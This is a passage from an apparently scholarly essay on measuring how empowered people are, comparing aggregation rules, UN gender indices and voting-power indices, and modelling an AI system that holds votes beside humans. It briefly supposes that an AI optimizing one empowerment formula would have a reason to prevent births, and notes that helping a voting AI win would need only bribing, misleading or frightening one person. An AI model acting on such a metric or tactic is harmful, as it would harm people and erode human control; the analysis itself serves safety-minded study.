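The effect is large. Twenty people with 16 options each score −0.32, the same as ten people with 8 options each, so doubling the population without reducing anyone's options ranks the same as Shared decline. Removing the two excluded people from Gain with exclusion raises P from −1.09 to 3, far above Present. In Heitzig and Potham's model the list of people is fixed, which limits the danger. Someone who dies presumably stays on the list with almost no power, so the death lowers the score. But an AI system that followed the formula and added people to the list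 as they were born would have a reason to prevent births.

Adding log₂ *n* to P, where *n* is the number of people, would solve this problem. With ξ at 1, the score would then be the logarithm of the harmonic mean, and an eleventh person with 16 options would leave it unchanged. But the score would share the average rule's weakness, since a newcomer with 12 options would still lower it and removing the least influential person would still raise it. P is therefore safest for comparing situations with the same people.

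### Chances, lifetimes and results

Suppose the ten people in Present agree to a lottery in which one of them, drawn at random, gets 1,024 options and the other nine get 2 each. Each person has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so each can expect an average of 104.2 options. The lottery gives everyone an equal prospect, and a better one in options than the 16 they have now, but it leads to Concentration whoever wins. How we judge it depends on whether people's chances or the result is what matters.

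Heitzig and Potham judge the result. They first combine people at each moment into P, then combine the moments, and only then combine the different ways the future could turn out:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γ·2^(−ηP₁) + γ²·2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

Here P₀, P₁ and so on are the scores at successive moments, γ is a discount factor below 1, and E is the average over possible futures. The parameter η (eta) sets how strongly the rule favours steady scores over time, and ρ (rho) sets how strongly it penalises uncertainty. Because of anonymity, P is −2.17 whoever wins the lottery. The first step therefore removes the uncertainty about who will win, and the lottery scores the same as a Concentration whose winner is known in advance.

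In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham also give the formula in the opposite order. It first works out each person's power over a lifetime, including the uncertainty, and combines people last, so it judges people by their chances. For a lottery drawn once, the order makes no difference when ξ, η and ρ all equal 1. Each person has a 90 per cent chance of 1/2 and a 10 per cent chance of 1/1,024, which averages 0.45, so the sum for ten people is 4.5, the same as for Concentration. The two orders give different results when the parameters differ. With ξ at 2 and the others at 1, the sum is 2.03 for the lottery and 2.25 for a fixed winner, and the lottery ranks higher because a lower sum is better. Present, at 0.04, still ranks far above both, because this formula also penalises uncertainty and each ticket is worth only about 2.2 options under it.

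Both orders have merit. A ruler who wins power by lot has wronged the others less than one who seizes it, and only the second order can reflect this. But a fair draw still leaves nine people with 2 options each, and a measure meant to detect disempowerment should not improve because they once had a chance of winning. Heitzig and Potham give other reasons for their choice, which they call pragmatic. A score for each moment makes it possible to discuss the balance of power between generations and between humanity and AI, and to use the score as a reward or a constraint for an AI system. Combining people before moments is also more common in applied welfare economics, while welfare philosophers more often do the reverse.

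The order also matters outside lotteries. Parfit asked whether priority should go to people who are worse off at the time or in their lives as a whole. Heitzig and Potham's main formula gives priority at each moment. An infant can bring about very little. If an infant has one option and nine adults have 16 each, the harmonic mean is 6.4, which puts this ordinary household below Shared decline. Every healthy society contains infants, and each one counts as much in the sum as 16 adults with 16 options each. The reverse order avoids much of this because an infant's lifetime includes adulthood. It would also give a different score if the ten people took turns as the winner, whereas the main formula scores each turn as Concentration.

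The uncertainty parameter, ρ, offers a way to answer Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection. With ξ, η and ρ all at 1, the formula favours the first kind of help both for Ana alone and for Ana and Ben together, which is their complaint. As ρ approaches zero, the formula ranks Ana's prospects by her average bits and favours the second kind of help, while a certain loss to Ana still counts for more than one to Ben. However, a system can calculate L step by step, working backwards from later states to earlier ones, only when ρ = 1, and this matters a great deal in any large model of the world.

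### The Gender Empowerment Measure

Thirty years before the first of these formulas appeared, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced the Gender Empowerment Measure, which treated inequality in nearly the same way. The *Human Development Report 1995* presented the measure and ranked 116 countries by it. It had three equally weighted parts: women's and men's shares of seats in parliament, their shares of managerial and professional jobs, and their earned income. According to UNDP, this measure and its companion, the Gender-Related Development Index, were its first gender indices.

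The report set an inequality aversion parameter, ε, at 2. Since ε is one more than ξ, this corresponds to ξ = 1 and produces a harmonic mean. Suppose women have 10 per cent of the seats in parliament and men have 90 per cent, and that each sex is half the population. The ordinary average of the two shares is 50, whatever the split. The harmonic mean is 2/(1/10 + 1/90) = 18. Parity would give 50, so the country gets 18/50 = 0.36 of the score for full parity. The score also falls when women hold more than half of the positions. In Hungary, where women held 58 per cent of managerial jobs, the same calculation gives 0.97.

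A harmonic mean cannot be calculated when a share is zero, because it involves dividing by each share. Five of the 116 countries had no women in parliament, so the report entered their share as 0.001 per cent, which gave them a score of practically zero for seats. Yet Kuwait, one of the five, ranked 93rd, ahead of India, which ranked 101st although women held 7.3 per cent of its seats. The harmonic mean penalised inequality between the sexes only within each part of the index, so a country could make up for a near-zero score on one part with a better score on another.

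Rich countries did well partly because the measure, unlike the UNDP's other indices, used average income without reducing the weight of high incomes. The *Human Development Report 1995* justified this choice by arguing that income gives people more possibilities to choose from, which is close to the idea of counting options. It also acknowledged that richer countries should rank higher on the basis of income alone. The index was therefore prioritarian between women and men but not between rich and poor countries.

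The measure also recorded what women and men did, which can differ from what they were able to do. The report noted that a low share of women in parliament could result from barriers or from choices women and men had made about their roles. Because the measure compared women with men as groups, it could not show how evenly women shared influence among themselves. Ten per cent of seats gave the same score whether the women holding them came from every part of society or from one family.

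Dijkstra, in *Towards a Fresh Start in Measuring Gender Equality*, called both 1995 indices a "false start" because they mixed absolute levels of welfare with equality between the sexes, which made them hard to interpret. A government could raise its score by making everyone richer while women's share stayed the same. Combining amount and evenness in a single number causes this problem, and using the harmonic mean does not remove it.

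In 2010, UNDP replaced the measure with the Gender Inequality Index. UN Women's *Towards improved measures of gender inequality* (2022) evaluated that index and proposed two new ones. The Global Gender Parity Index compares women with men, and the Women's Empowerment Index measures how much power and freedom women have.

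## Maximin and minimum thresholds

Maximin, which considers only the least influential person, ranks Present (16 options) first, followed by Shared decline (8), Concentration (2) and Gain with exclusion (1). The winner in Concentration has 1,024 options, but the ranking would be the same if they had a million. A prioritarian rule comes close to maximin when ξ is very high, but under maximin even the smallest loss to the least influential person outweighs any gain to others.

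### Ties at the bottom

Maximin ranks Concentration equal to a situation in which all ten people have 2 options, because the lowest figure is 2 in both. Leximin, short for lexical maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the worst-off people in the two situations, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. Here the first nine comparisons are ties and the tenth, 1,024 against 2, puts Concentration ahead. Unlike maximin, leximin therefore meets the strict form of the improvement requirement.

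Some people would break the tie the other way. Van Parijs (2021), in *Unjust inequalities*, distinguishes three readings of maximin. On the plainest reading, the two situations are equally good. On a more egalitarian reading, inequality is acceptable only if it helps the worst off, so Concentration is worse. On a less egalitarian reading, inequality is objectionable only if it harms the worst off, so Concentration is acceptable.

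Van Parijs thinks the choice of reading matters little in practice, because real alternatives are rarely so limited. If one person can have 1,024 options while the others have 2, another arrangement probably gives that person fewer options and the others 3, which is better on all three readings. This assumes that the first person's influence can be converted into influence for the others, which is easier with money than with a surgeon's skill.

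### Rawls on offices and political liberties

Rawls made maximin famous through his difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". He measures advantage by primary goods, such as income, wealth and the powers of office, which people need whatever their plans in life. A hospital director may therefore have many more options than a porter if the director's post is open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and the arrangement does more for the least advantaged than any alternative.

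The right to vote and to stand for office falls under a separate principle. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) gives each person an equal right to a fully adequate scheme of basic liberties, which takes priority over the difference principle. A government may not deny a group political liberties on the grounds that the group might block policies needed for economic growth, even if the group would share in that growth. Rawls also wants political liberties to have a fair value, so that equally able and motivated citizens have roughly equal chances of political influence, whether rich or poor.

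Power of office and political influence are treated differently because one person's power of office can help people who lack it, as when a director's authority to move staff improves care for the poorest patients. Unequal political influence, by contrast, affects who writes the rules, including the rules about which inequalities to allow. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a related passage from Rawls, which holds that a fair agreement on principles of justice must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, including de facto political power.

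Suppose nine people have 17 options each and a tenth has 64. If she has them because she runs the hospital, the difference principle can prefer this to Present. If she has them because she alone chooses the government, Rawls's first principle forbids it, although everyone has more options than before. A measure of influence that followed Rawls would have to record political influence separately and test it for equality. (Rawls requires this priority only under reasonably favourable conditions, when a society's institutions and economy allow people to exercise the liberties effectively.)

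### The argument from ignorance

Rawls's argument for the difference principle has two main premises:

1. Principles are just if free and equal people would agree to them without knowing their own talents or place in society.
2. People in that position would judge each arrangement by its worst place, since any of them might end up there.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepts the use of imagined ignorance, which he had used before Rawls, but rejects the second premise. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the dull job, however unlikely a crash is, and would also rule out ever crossing a street.

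Harsanyi thinks rational people would instead weigh outcomes by their probability. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten people would choose Concentration to maximize the average number of options, or Gain with exclusion to maximize the average in bits. But Harsanyi would average well-being, so a person who dreaded having no choice could still prefer Present. Defenders of Rawls can reply that choosing between whole societies, once and without reliable probabilities, is unlike choosing between flights and trains.

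Arrow also questioned how Rawls gets from this state of ignorance, which Rawls calls the original position, to maximin. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about morality and that neither made a technical error. Rawls leaves out probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi gives everyone an equal chance of each place in society to represent impersonality. If Moehler is right, decision theory alone can't determine whether to rank societies by the worst place in them.

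### Real freedom for those with the least of it

Van Parijs applies maximin to real freedom, which is much closer to influence than Rawls's primary goods are. By real freedom he means the capacity, not just the right, to do whatever one might wish to do. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) lists his three conditions for a free society: a well-enforced structure of rights, self-ownership, and the greatest possible opportunity for each person to do whatever they might want to do. The third condition requires that the person with the least opportunity have at least as much as the person with the least would have under any other feasible arrangement.

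His case for maximin starts from the claim that justice concerns the possibilities people have, not what they make of them. He adds that most people's incomes are largely gifts, the result of circumstances they did nothing to bring about, such as holding one of the better jobs when others who could do it are unemployed. Taxing these gifts to give everyone the highest sustainable basic income therefore takes away little that anyone can claim to have earned. He does not propose equalizing the gifts, because some inequality increases the total available to share. He regards maximin as an appealing compromise between sharing equally and maximizing the total.

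Inequality can help the worst-off by rewarding people for useful work or by enabling them to do it. A college that wants its rowing team to win, for example, might feed the rowers better after a race as a reward, or before it to make them stronger. Enabling people to do useful work is usually the better reason for giving them more influence. A fire chief needs the power to close roads to do her job, whether or not she enjoys having it.

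Critics dispute several of these steps. *Real freedom and distributive justice* questions whether any kind of freedom is the right basis for comparing people. *Real Freedom for All Revisited* (2017) accepts the link between real freedom and the highest sustainable basic income but disputes how Van Parijs would compensate people for unequal internal endowments, such as talents. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that talented people who demand high pay for their best work are holding society to ransom. Van Parijs partly concedes this, and would call inequalities that serve as incentives justified but not just.

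Van Parijs considers the objection from reciprocity the most serious. Many people think that those who contribute more should receive more, even if a different arrangement would do more for those with the least. He replies that fair rewards within a joint venture can come on top of everyone's basic entitlements, and that people can show esteem for those who serve others. He admits that neither distinction is as tight as he would like.

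Another difficulty matters more for influence than for income. An inequality that raises the minimum today may let the better-off fund campaigns and do favours for policymakers, and so stop the redistribution that was supposed to help the worst off. Van Parijs answers that such an inequality then fails the maximin test. Rawls guards against the same danger with a separate principle, which Van Parijs does not use here. But anyone applying Van Parijs's test has to predict whether the better-off will stop the redistribution, because the current minimum may look adequate until they do.

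### One person's veto

Suppose eight billion people have 16 options each, and a reform would give all but one of them 64 while leaving the last person with 15. The reform is worse than the status quo under both maximin and leximin, and it would still be worse if everyone else gained a million options.

In one of Harsanyi's cases, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because they are the less fortunate of the two. In another case, society can pay either to educate a gifted person in higher mathematics or to give a severely disabled person training that would bring a trivial improvement, and the principle requires the training.

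Rawls intended the difference principle for a society's basic institutions, so the doctor's decision lies outside its scope. This reply does not help someone who wants to rank every situation by its least influential person. Rawls also defended the priority of the worst off with Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi finds this argument forced, because denying someone a resource they had no prior right to is not using them merely as a means. He adds that if it were, denying the first patient a cure to prolong the second patient's life slightly would be the worse violation.

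Letting one person's loss outweigh any gains to others has some appeal when that person loses their last real choice. But maximin does not limit this to such cases, because it treats a drop from 16 options to 15 as decisive whenever it lowers the minimum. A single data error can also determine the score, for example if a census wrongly records one person out of eight billion as having no options beyond their current life.

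### People who are always at the bottom

Infants lower Heitzig and Potham's score, but under maximin, infants and patients in a coma determine the societal score. Adding a newborn with one option to each of the four situations makes the minimum 1 in all of them, so maximin ranks them equally. In any real country, the minimum would stay the same whatever happened to everyone else.

Leximin solves this problem because the newborns tie, and comparing the next lowest figures, 16, 8, 2 and 1, restores the original order. But this works only when the same number of people are at the bottom. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and the only people with just one option are 100 newborns in the first country and 101 in the second. Leximin ranks the first country higher even if every adult there has 2 options and every adult in the second has 1,000.

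Counting only adults who can make and carry out decisions removes newborns from the measure, but it can also hide changes that matter. A paralysed patient who receives a device that turns eye movements into speech gains a great deal of influence, and a measure that left out the gravely ill would miss it. Judging each person's influence over their whole life would also deal with infancy, but not with lifelong severe disability.

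Maximin can also compare the worst-off group instead of the worst-off individual, as Van Parijs often does when he writes of the worst-off category. The ranking can then depend on the group's size. Averaging the options of the two least influential of the ten people leaves the maximin ranking unchanged, but averaging those of the three least influential gives Gain with exclusion (1 + 1 + 64) / 3 = 22 options, which puts it first, ahead of Present.

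### Claims of similar strength

Partial aggregation, a more ambitious reply to the veto, lets people's claims add up, but only against claims of roughly similar strength. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) starts from two common judgments. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Adding up all claims fits only the first judgment, while looking only at the largest individual loss fits only the second.

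*On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, in steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the lower the level they would start from.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it.
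5. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Applied to influence, the principle prevents someone with a trivial loss from vetoing a reform. If one person would drop from 16 options to 15, losing 0.09 bits, while everyone else would gain 2 bits, that person's claim is irrelevant and the reform goes ahead. The principle also protects a person's last remaining choice. If a reform would leave someone who had 2 options with 1, and give eight billion others a seventeenth option each, their gains of 0.09 bits would be irrelevant next to the loss of a whole bit.

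Gain with exclusion is harder to judge. Compared with Present, two people lose 4 bits each and eight gain 2 bits each. If claims half as strong as the strongest are relevant, the eight people's total gain of 16 bits outweighs the loss of 8, and Gain with exclusion ranks higher, unless the extra strength of claims from people at a low level reverses this. If claims must be at least three quarters as strong, the eight people's claims don't count and Present ranks higher. Voorhoeve's principle allows either cut-off.

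Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that the principle requires choices that go round in a circle, and that Voorhoeve does not succeed in solving the problems this creates. An example with influence shows how a circle arises. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as its strongest rival, and a helper can protect only one of three groups:

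- one person who would lose 4 bits
- ten people who would lose 1.5 bits each
- a hundred people who would lose 0.5 bits each

The ten outweigh the one, by 15 bits to 4, and the hundred outweigh the ten, by 50 bits to 15. But the claims of the hundred are irrelevant against the one person's 4 bits, so the one outweighs the hundred. A helper who faces one pair at a time can follow the principle, but an index must rank situations, and no ranking fits all three results. *Partial aggregation in ethics* (Horton, 2021) finds difficulties both in versions of the principle that rank outcomes and in versions that only determine which actions are permissible.

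Partial aggregation also affects how much weight very large future populations receive. In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) argues that partial aggregation conflicts with strong longtermism, the view that in many decisions we ought to choose whatever makes the very long-run future go best. He thinks longtermists would do better to argue against partial aggregation than to adapt their view to it.

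### Counting people above a minimum

A threshold rule counts how many people have at least a set minimum of influence. With a minimum of 8 options, the count is ten in Present, one in Concentration, ten in Shared decline and eight in Gain with exclusion. The next table shows the counts for other minimums.

| Minimum | Present | Concentration | Shared decline | Gain with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
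| 2 options | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 options | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 16 options | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 32 options | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

A threshold rule gives nobody a veto. A newborn simply fails, and the count can still change when other people's influence does.

The drawback is that the count ignores changes that don't move anyone across the line. At a minimum of 8, halving everyone's options in Present doesn't change the count. The rule can also reward taking from the weakest. If Ana has 7 options and Ben has 2, moving one option from Ben to Ana raises the count from 0 to 1. Van Parijs likewise criticises poverty counts because officials who try to reduce them end up giving priority to the least poor.

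He also objects to sufficientarians, who think inequality is unproblematic once everyone has enough. He asks how anyone can decide that the worst off have enough, and why their having enough should justify giving others more if the worst off could have had more instead. He grants that the two views may recommend similar policies now, since nobody would dare claim that everyone already has enough.

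### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index applies a threshold rule to survey data. A woman counts as empowered if she has adequate achievements in indicators that together carry at least 80 per cent of the weight. The index covers five areas: production, resources, income, leadership and time use. Wikigender describes the leadership indicators as membership of economic or social groups and comfort speaking in public. The Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI) launched the index in March 2012 with the United States Agency for International Development and the International Food Policy Research Institute, according to OPHI's *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*.

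The index combines a score for women in the five areas with a score for parity between women and men in the same household:

Index = 0.9 × (Hₑ + Hₙ × Aₐ) + 0.1 × GPI

Hₑ is the share of women who are empowered, Hₙ is the share who are not, and Aₐ is the average adequacy score of those who are not. A published calculation for Bangladesh gives women a score of 0.732 in the five areas and a Gender Parity Index (GPI) of 0.899, so the overall index is 0.75. The score of 0.732 could mean that 40 per cent of women are empowered and the rest average 0.55, or that 20 per cent are empowered and the rest average about 0.67. Readers also need Hₑ to know which is the case.

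A later version for evaluating development projects, pro-WEAI, has ten indicators, including self-efficacy, ownership of land and other assets, and membership of influential groups. In the calculation for one person, as explained in AIR's *Gender Analysis in Development Part 2* (2023), achievement on each indicator is rated adequate or not, each indicator carries a tenth of the weight, and a score of 0.8 counts as empowered. IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025) uses the same cut-off, 8 of 10. An earlier version required 9 of 12, or 75 per cent, according to Rural 21's *Measuring women’s empowerment in agricultural development projects*, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

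The formula improves on a simple count of empowered women because it includes gains below the cut-off. Each empowered woman adds 1 to the total and each other woman adds her score, so a woman who goes from three adequate indicators to four adds 0.1. But going from seven to eight adds 0.3, because her contribution jumps from 0.7 to 1. A project therefore gets three times as much credit for helping women just below the cut-off as for giving the same help to women far below it. Dividing the scores below the cut-off by 0.8 would remove the jump, since each additional indicator up to the cut-off would then add 0.125.

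The cut-off also lets women make up for some weaknesses with strengths in other indicators. A woman can own no land and have no say over income and still count as empowered if she is adequate in the other eight indicators. Anyone who thinks some choices are indispensable would have to require adequacy in the matching indicators separately.

### Which rule people choose for others

*How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) tested which rule people follow when they choose for others whose tastes conflict. Online participants played a hotel manager who had to serve one drink to two guests. They saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks and made 20 such choices. In one example, each rule leads to a different drink.

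| Enjoyment of the two guests | Rule that picks this drink |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Smallest difference between the guests |
| 5 and 8 | Maximin |
| 4 and 11 | Total |
| 12 and 2 | Highest figure for any one guest |

Gates and colleagues then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each rule. In the basic version, maximin fitted best for 83 per cent of the 36 participants, and the total fitted best for 3 per cent. When a robot served the drinks, maximin still fitted best for 63 per cent. Differences between versions of the task in the rules people favoured were not statistically significant.

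In one version participants were guests but did not know which, as behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Maximin then best fitted the choices of only 48 per cent, while 27 per cent favoured the highest single figure and 18 per cent the total. This counts somewhat against the claim that people who do not know their own place choose maximin, but it is weak evidence against Rawls because little is at stake in a drink and the choices did not affect participants' pay. Some participants treated the question as a gamble.

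When participants served the same two guests several times, they seemed to keep a running total for each guest. Twice serving the drink worth 5 to one guest and 8 to the other leaves the first with only 10. Serving the drink worth 4 and 11, then the one worth 12 and 2, leaves them with 16 and 13. If people judge influence this way, they may accept someone having little of it for a while, provided it evens out over time.

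These results are weak evidence about situations like Concentration. The experiment had two recipients, small positive numbers and no extreme trade-offs, and nobody lost anything they already had. Gates and colleagues do not know whether the pattern would hold in larger groups. They expect people to change rules as trade-offs become more extreme, and a veto over gains to billions is among the most extreme.

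Earlier studies also found that how people choose to divide goods depends on what is at stake. When Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to divide fruit that the recipients needed for their health, 82 per cent chose the maximin division. When the recipients merely liked the fruit, 28 per cent chose it and 35 per cent chose the division with the largest total benefit. For people who have little influence, it may resemble a need, since an option can mean being able to leave a violent home. For people who have more, it may resemble a taste, since an option can mean a wider choice of holidays.

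In another of these studies, by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, people behind a veil of ignorance preferred to maximise average income subject to a minimum for everyone. The same rule for influence would exclude any situation in which someone falls below the minimum, then choose the one with the highest average. With a minimum of 8 options, only Present and Shared decline qualify, and Present has the higher average. With a minimum of 2, Concentration also qualifies and has the highest average, 104.2.

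## Influence over shared decisions and the power of groups

The ten people in Present might govern their country by voting, or they might live under a foreign governor who leaves each of them the same 16 private options and decides everything else himself. One vote among many rarely changes a result, so the right to vote adds almost nothing to what a person can reliably bring about, and everyone has 16 options in both countries. The total, average, prioritarian, maximin and threshold rules all rank the two countries as equal. These rules share the premise that a society's empowerment depends only on how much influence each member has, which Heitzig and Potham call individualism.

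The premise suits private choices better than public ones. Ana can move to another town while Ben stays, but their town can't build a dam for one of them and not the other. Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl note in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making* that everyone "consumes" the same outcome of a public decision. They define a person's power over such a decision as how much worse off that person's presence makes everybody else, and they call power equal when this amount is the same for all. This measures how evenly people share a decision, but not how much say they have. If the governor ignores all ten people, nobody's presence makes the others worse off, so their power is equal even though none of them has any.

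Keeping the premise requires a way to assign each person a share of the influence over a shared decision. Political scientists and game theorists have worked on this since the 1940s.

### The chance of being pivotal

A person's share of the votes is a poor measure of their influence. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Any two members form a majority, so the member with 15 per cent has as much influence as the member with 48. In an example from Abizadeh's *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, the shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, so the member with 60 per cent decides everything and the other two have no influence.

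Lionel Penrose proposed a better measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is a voter's chance of being pivotal if everyone else votes at random. A voter is pivotal if changing their vote would change the result, given how the others voted. For *n* voters,

PB = (combinations of the others' votes that make this voter pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

With five voters and simple majority, the other four can vote in 16 ways. A voter is pivotal when those four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16, so each voter's chance of being pivotal is 0.375 and the total across all five is 1.875. Under a dictator, one person is always pivotal and the other four never are, so the total is 1.

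The measure also gives the probability that a voter is on the winning side, which is 1/2 + PB/2 under random voting. This is 69 per cent for each of the five voters under simple majority. Under a dictatorship, it is 100 per cent for the dictator and 50 per cent for each subject, who agrees with the dictator half the time by chance.

### Why simple majority has the highest total

In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley proved that no other yes-or-no voting rule for the same number of voters gives a higher total than simple majority. This follows from a fact Napel mentions in a footnote. If a coalition is a set of people who vote yes, the number of times a voter is pivotal equals the number of winning coalitions that include the voter minus the number that don't.

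Each winning coalition therefore adds its number of members minus its number of non-members to the total over all voters. A rule gets the highest total by letting a coalition win exactly when its members outnumber the rest. With five voters, the ten coalitions of three add 1 each, the five coalitions of four add 3 each, and the full group adds 5, for a total of 30. Dividing by 16 gives 1.875. A dictatorship has a lower total because the dictator can win alone, and that coalition adds 1 − 4 = −3.

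The total thus measures agreement between the voters and the results. On average, 3.44 of the five people are on the winning side under simple majority and 3 under a dictator.

*Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) gives each person's chance of being pivotal in a large electorate of N voters as roughly 2/√(2πN). With a million voters, the chance is about 0.0008 and the total across voters is about 798. That total is over 400 times as high as in the group of five, but each person has far less say, so the larger electorate is more empowered under the total rule and less empowered under the average rule.

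The total would rise further, to about 1,128, if the million people split into two equal electorates that decided separately. It would reach a million if each person decided alone. Deciding alone makes sense for matters such as where each person lives, but not for the climate, which they all share.

### Orders of support

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. They considered every order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the voter who turns the coalition from losing to winning is pivotal. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of these orders in which the voter is pivotal.

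Because every order has exactly one pivotal voter, the indices always sum to one. Five equal voters have 0.2 each, while a dictator has 1 and the subjects have 0. The index can show how influence over a decision is divided, but its total doesn't measure how much influence people have, because it is 1 under both dictatorship and majority rule. Other measures that treat influence as a share have the same limitation.

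### When people vote alike

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is based on random voting, in which each voter is equally likely to say yes or no, whatever the others do. But real voters read the same news and share interests. Kirsch compares this assumption with others, including one in which all voters have the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In that case, a voter's chance of being pivotal equals the Shapley-Shubik index.

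| How people vote | Chance of being pivotal, 5 voters | Chance of being pivotal, 1 million voters | Chance of being on the winning side, 5 voters | Chance of being on the winning side, 1 million voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at random | 0.375 | 0.0008 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| With a shared leaning | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Always unanimously | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When people vote more alike, each of them is pivotal less often, but they get what they want more often. In the last row, five people decide everything, yet their total influence is zero because none of them is ever pivotal. Adding up their chances of being pivotal therefore gives the wrong answer about the group's power, and weighting those chances can't correct it because the sum is still zero.

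The large total for a million voters also depends on each voter being exactly as likely to vote yes as no. If each voter had a 51 per cent chance of voting yes instead of 50, a tie among the others would become so unlikely that each voter's chance of being pivotal would fall to about one in 10⁹⁰. The figure of 798 is therefore a poor guide to elections in which one side is ahead.

A bloc that always votes together can deprive particular people of influence. Suppose the ten people decide by simple majority, which takes six votes, and the same six always vote together. The random-voting calculation gives all ten a 0.246 chance of being pivotal, but the other four are never pivotal and win only when the six agree with them. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that majoritarians overlook the power of numbers and so can't explain the inequality that members of such persistent minorities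 face.

Abizadeh objects that the Penrose-Banzhaf measure counts a vote only when it is pivotal. If three voters deciding by majority rule all reject a proposal, none of them is pivotal, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped to defeat it. He compares them to two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Each helps to cause the death, although either shot alone would have killed the victim.

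His alternative, the Recursive Measure, gives partial credit in such cases. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) calculates that each of three unanimous voters under majority rule has an efficacy of 2/3. If any one voter switched sides, the other two would both be pivotal, so each voter is pivotal in two of the three cases.

Partial credit describes who helped to cause a result better than it describes what each person could have brought about. When three people vote unanimously under majority rule, each contributes to the outcome, but none could have prevented it alone. Influence measured by a person's options depends on what that person could have changed, so partial credit for contributing does not solve the problem.

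### An AI system with votes of its own

Suppose an AI system now votes alongside the five people, who still have one vote each. The system might vote as a shareholder's agent or as a member of a board. A simple majority still decides, and the Penrose-Banzhaf figures again assume that everyone, including the system, votes at random.

| Votes held by the AI system | Each person's chance of being pivotal | Total for the five people | Five people's combined Shapley-Shubik index | People who must vote together to be sure of winning |
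|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 1.875 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Impossible |

If the system has two votes, there are seven votes in total and a proposal needs four to pass. A person is pivotal if the system votes yes and exactly one of the other four people does, or if the system votes no and exactly three of them vote yes. Each case has a probability of 1/8, so the person is pivotal with probability 0.25. If the system has four votes, a person is pivotal only when the other four people all vote the opposite way from the system, which has a probability of 0.0625.

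The system then holds 44 per cent of the votes and is pivotal 94 per cent of the time. The people's total influence has fallen by five sixths. But if all five vote together, they have five of the nine votes and always win, as they did before the system had any votes. Every measure based on individuals therefore falls sharply, even though the group can still decide anything its members all agree on.

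The collective power of the five, meaning what they can bring about when they act together, has become harder to use. They could originally win with two defectors, but now they lose if even one person defects. Suppose each person votes with the group 90 per cent of the time and otherwise sides with the system. The group then wins 99 per cent of the time when the system has no votes, 92 per cent when it has two and 59 per cent when it has four. Anyone who wanted to help the system win would now need to bribe, mislead or frighten only one person. Each person's low chance of being pivotal is therefore a warning, because here it means that the people depend on near-perfect agreement.

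### What people need in order to act together

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for acting jointly. Each member must intend the group to achieve a shared goal and intend to do their own part in a plan to achieve it. They must form these intentions partly because they believe the others are forming them too, and all of this must be common knowledge. Five people who each privately dislike the system's proposal, but think the other four support it, do not meet the conditions for jointly rejecting it.

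A lasting group also needs to form consistent views, which majority voting on each question does not guarantee. Suppose three councillors vote on whether a bridge is unsafe, whether the town can afford to repair it, and whether to repair it. All agree that the town should repair the bridge only if it is unsafe and the town can afford the repairs.

| | Is the bridge unsafe? | Can the town afford repairs? | Should it repair the bridge? |
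|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes are inconsistent even though each councillor's are consistent. The council can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and accepting the conclusion that follows, although two of its three members then oppose the result. List and Pettit conclude that what a group thinks depends on how it is organised as well as on what its members think. If so, two societies with identical individuals could differ in what they can do together, which individualism rules out.

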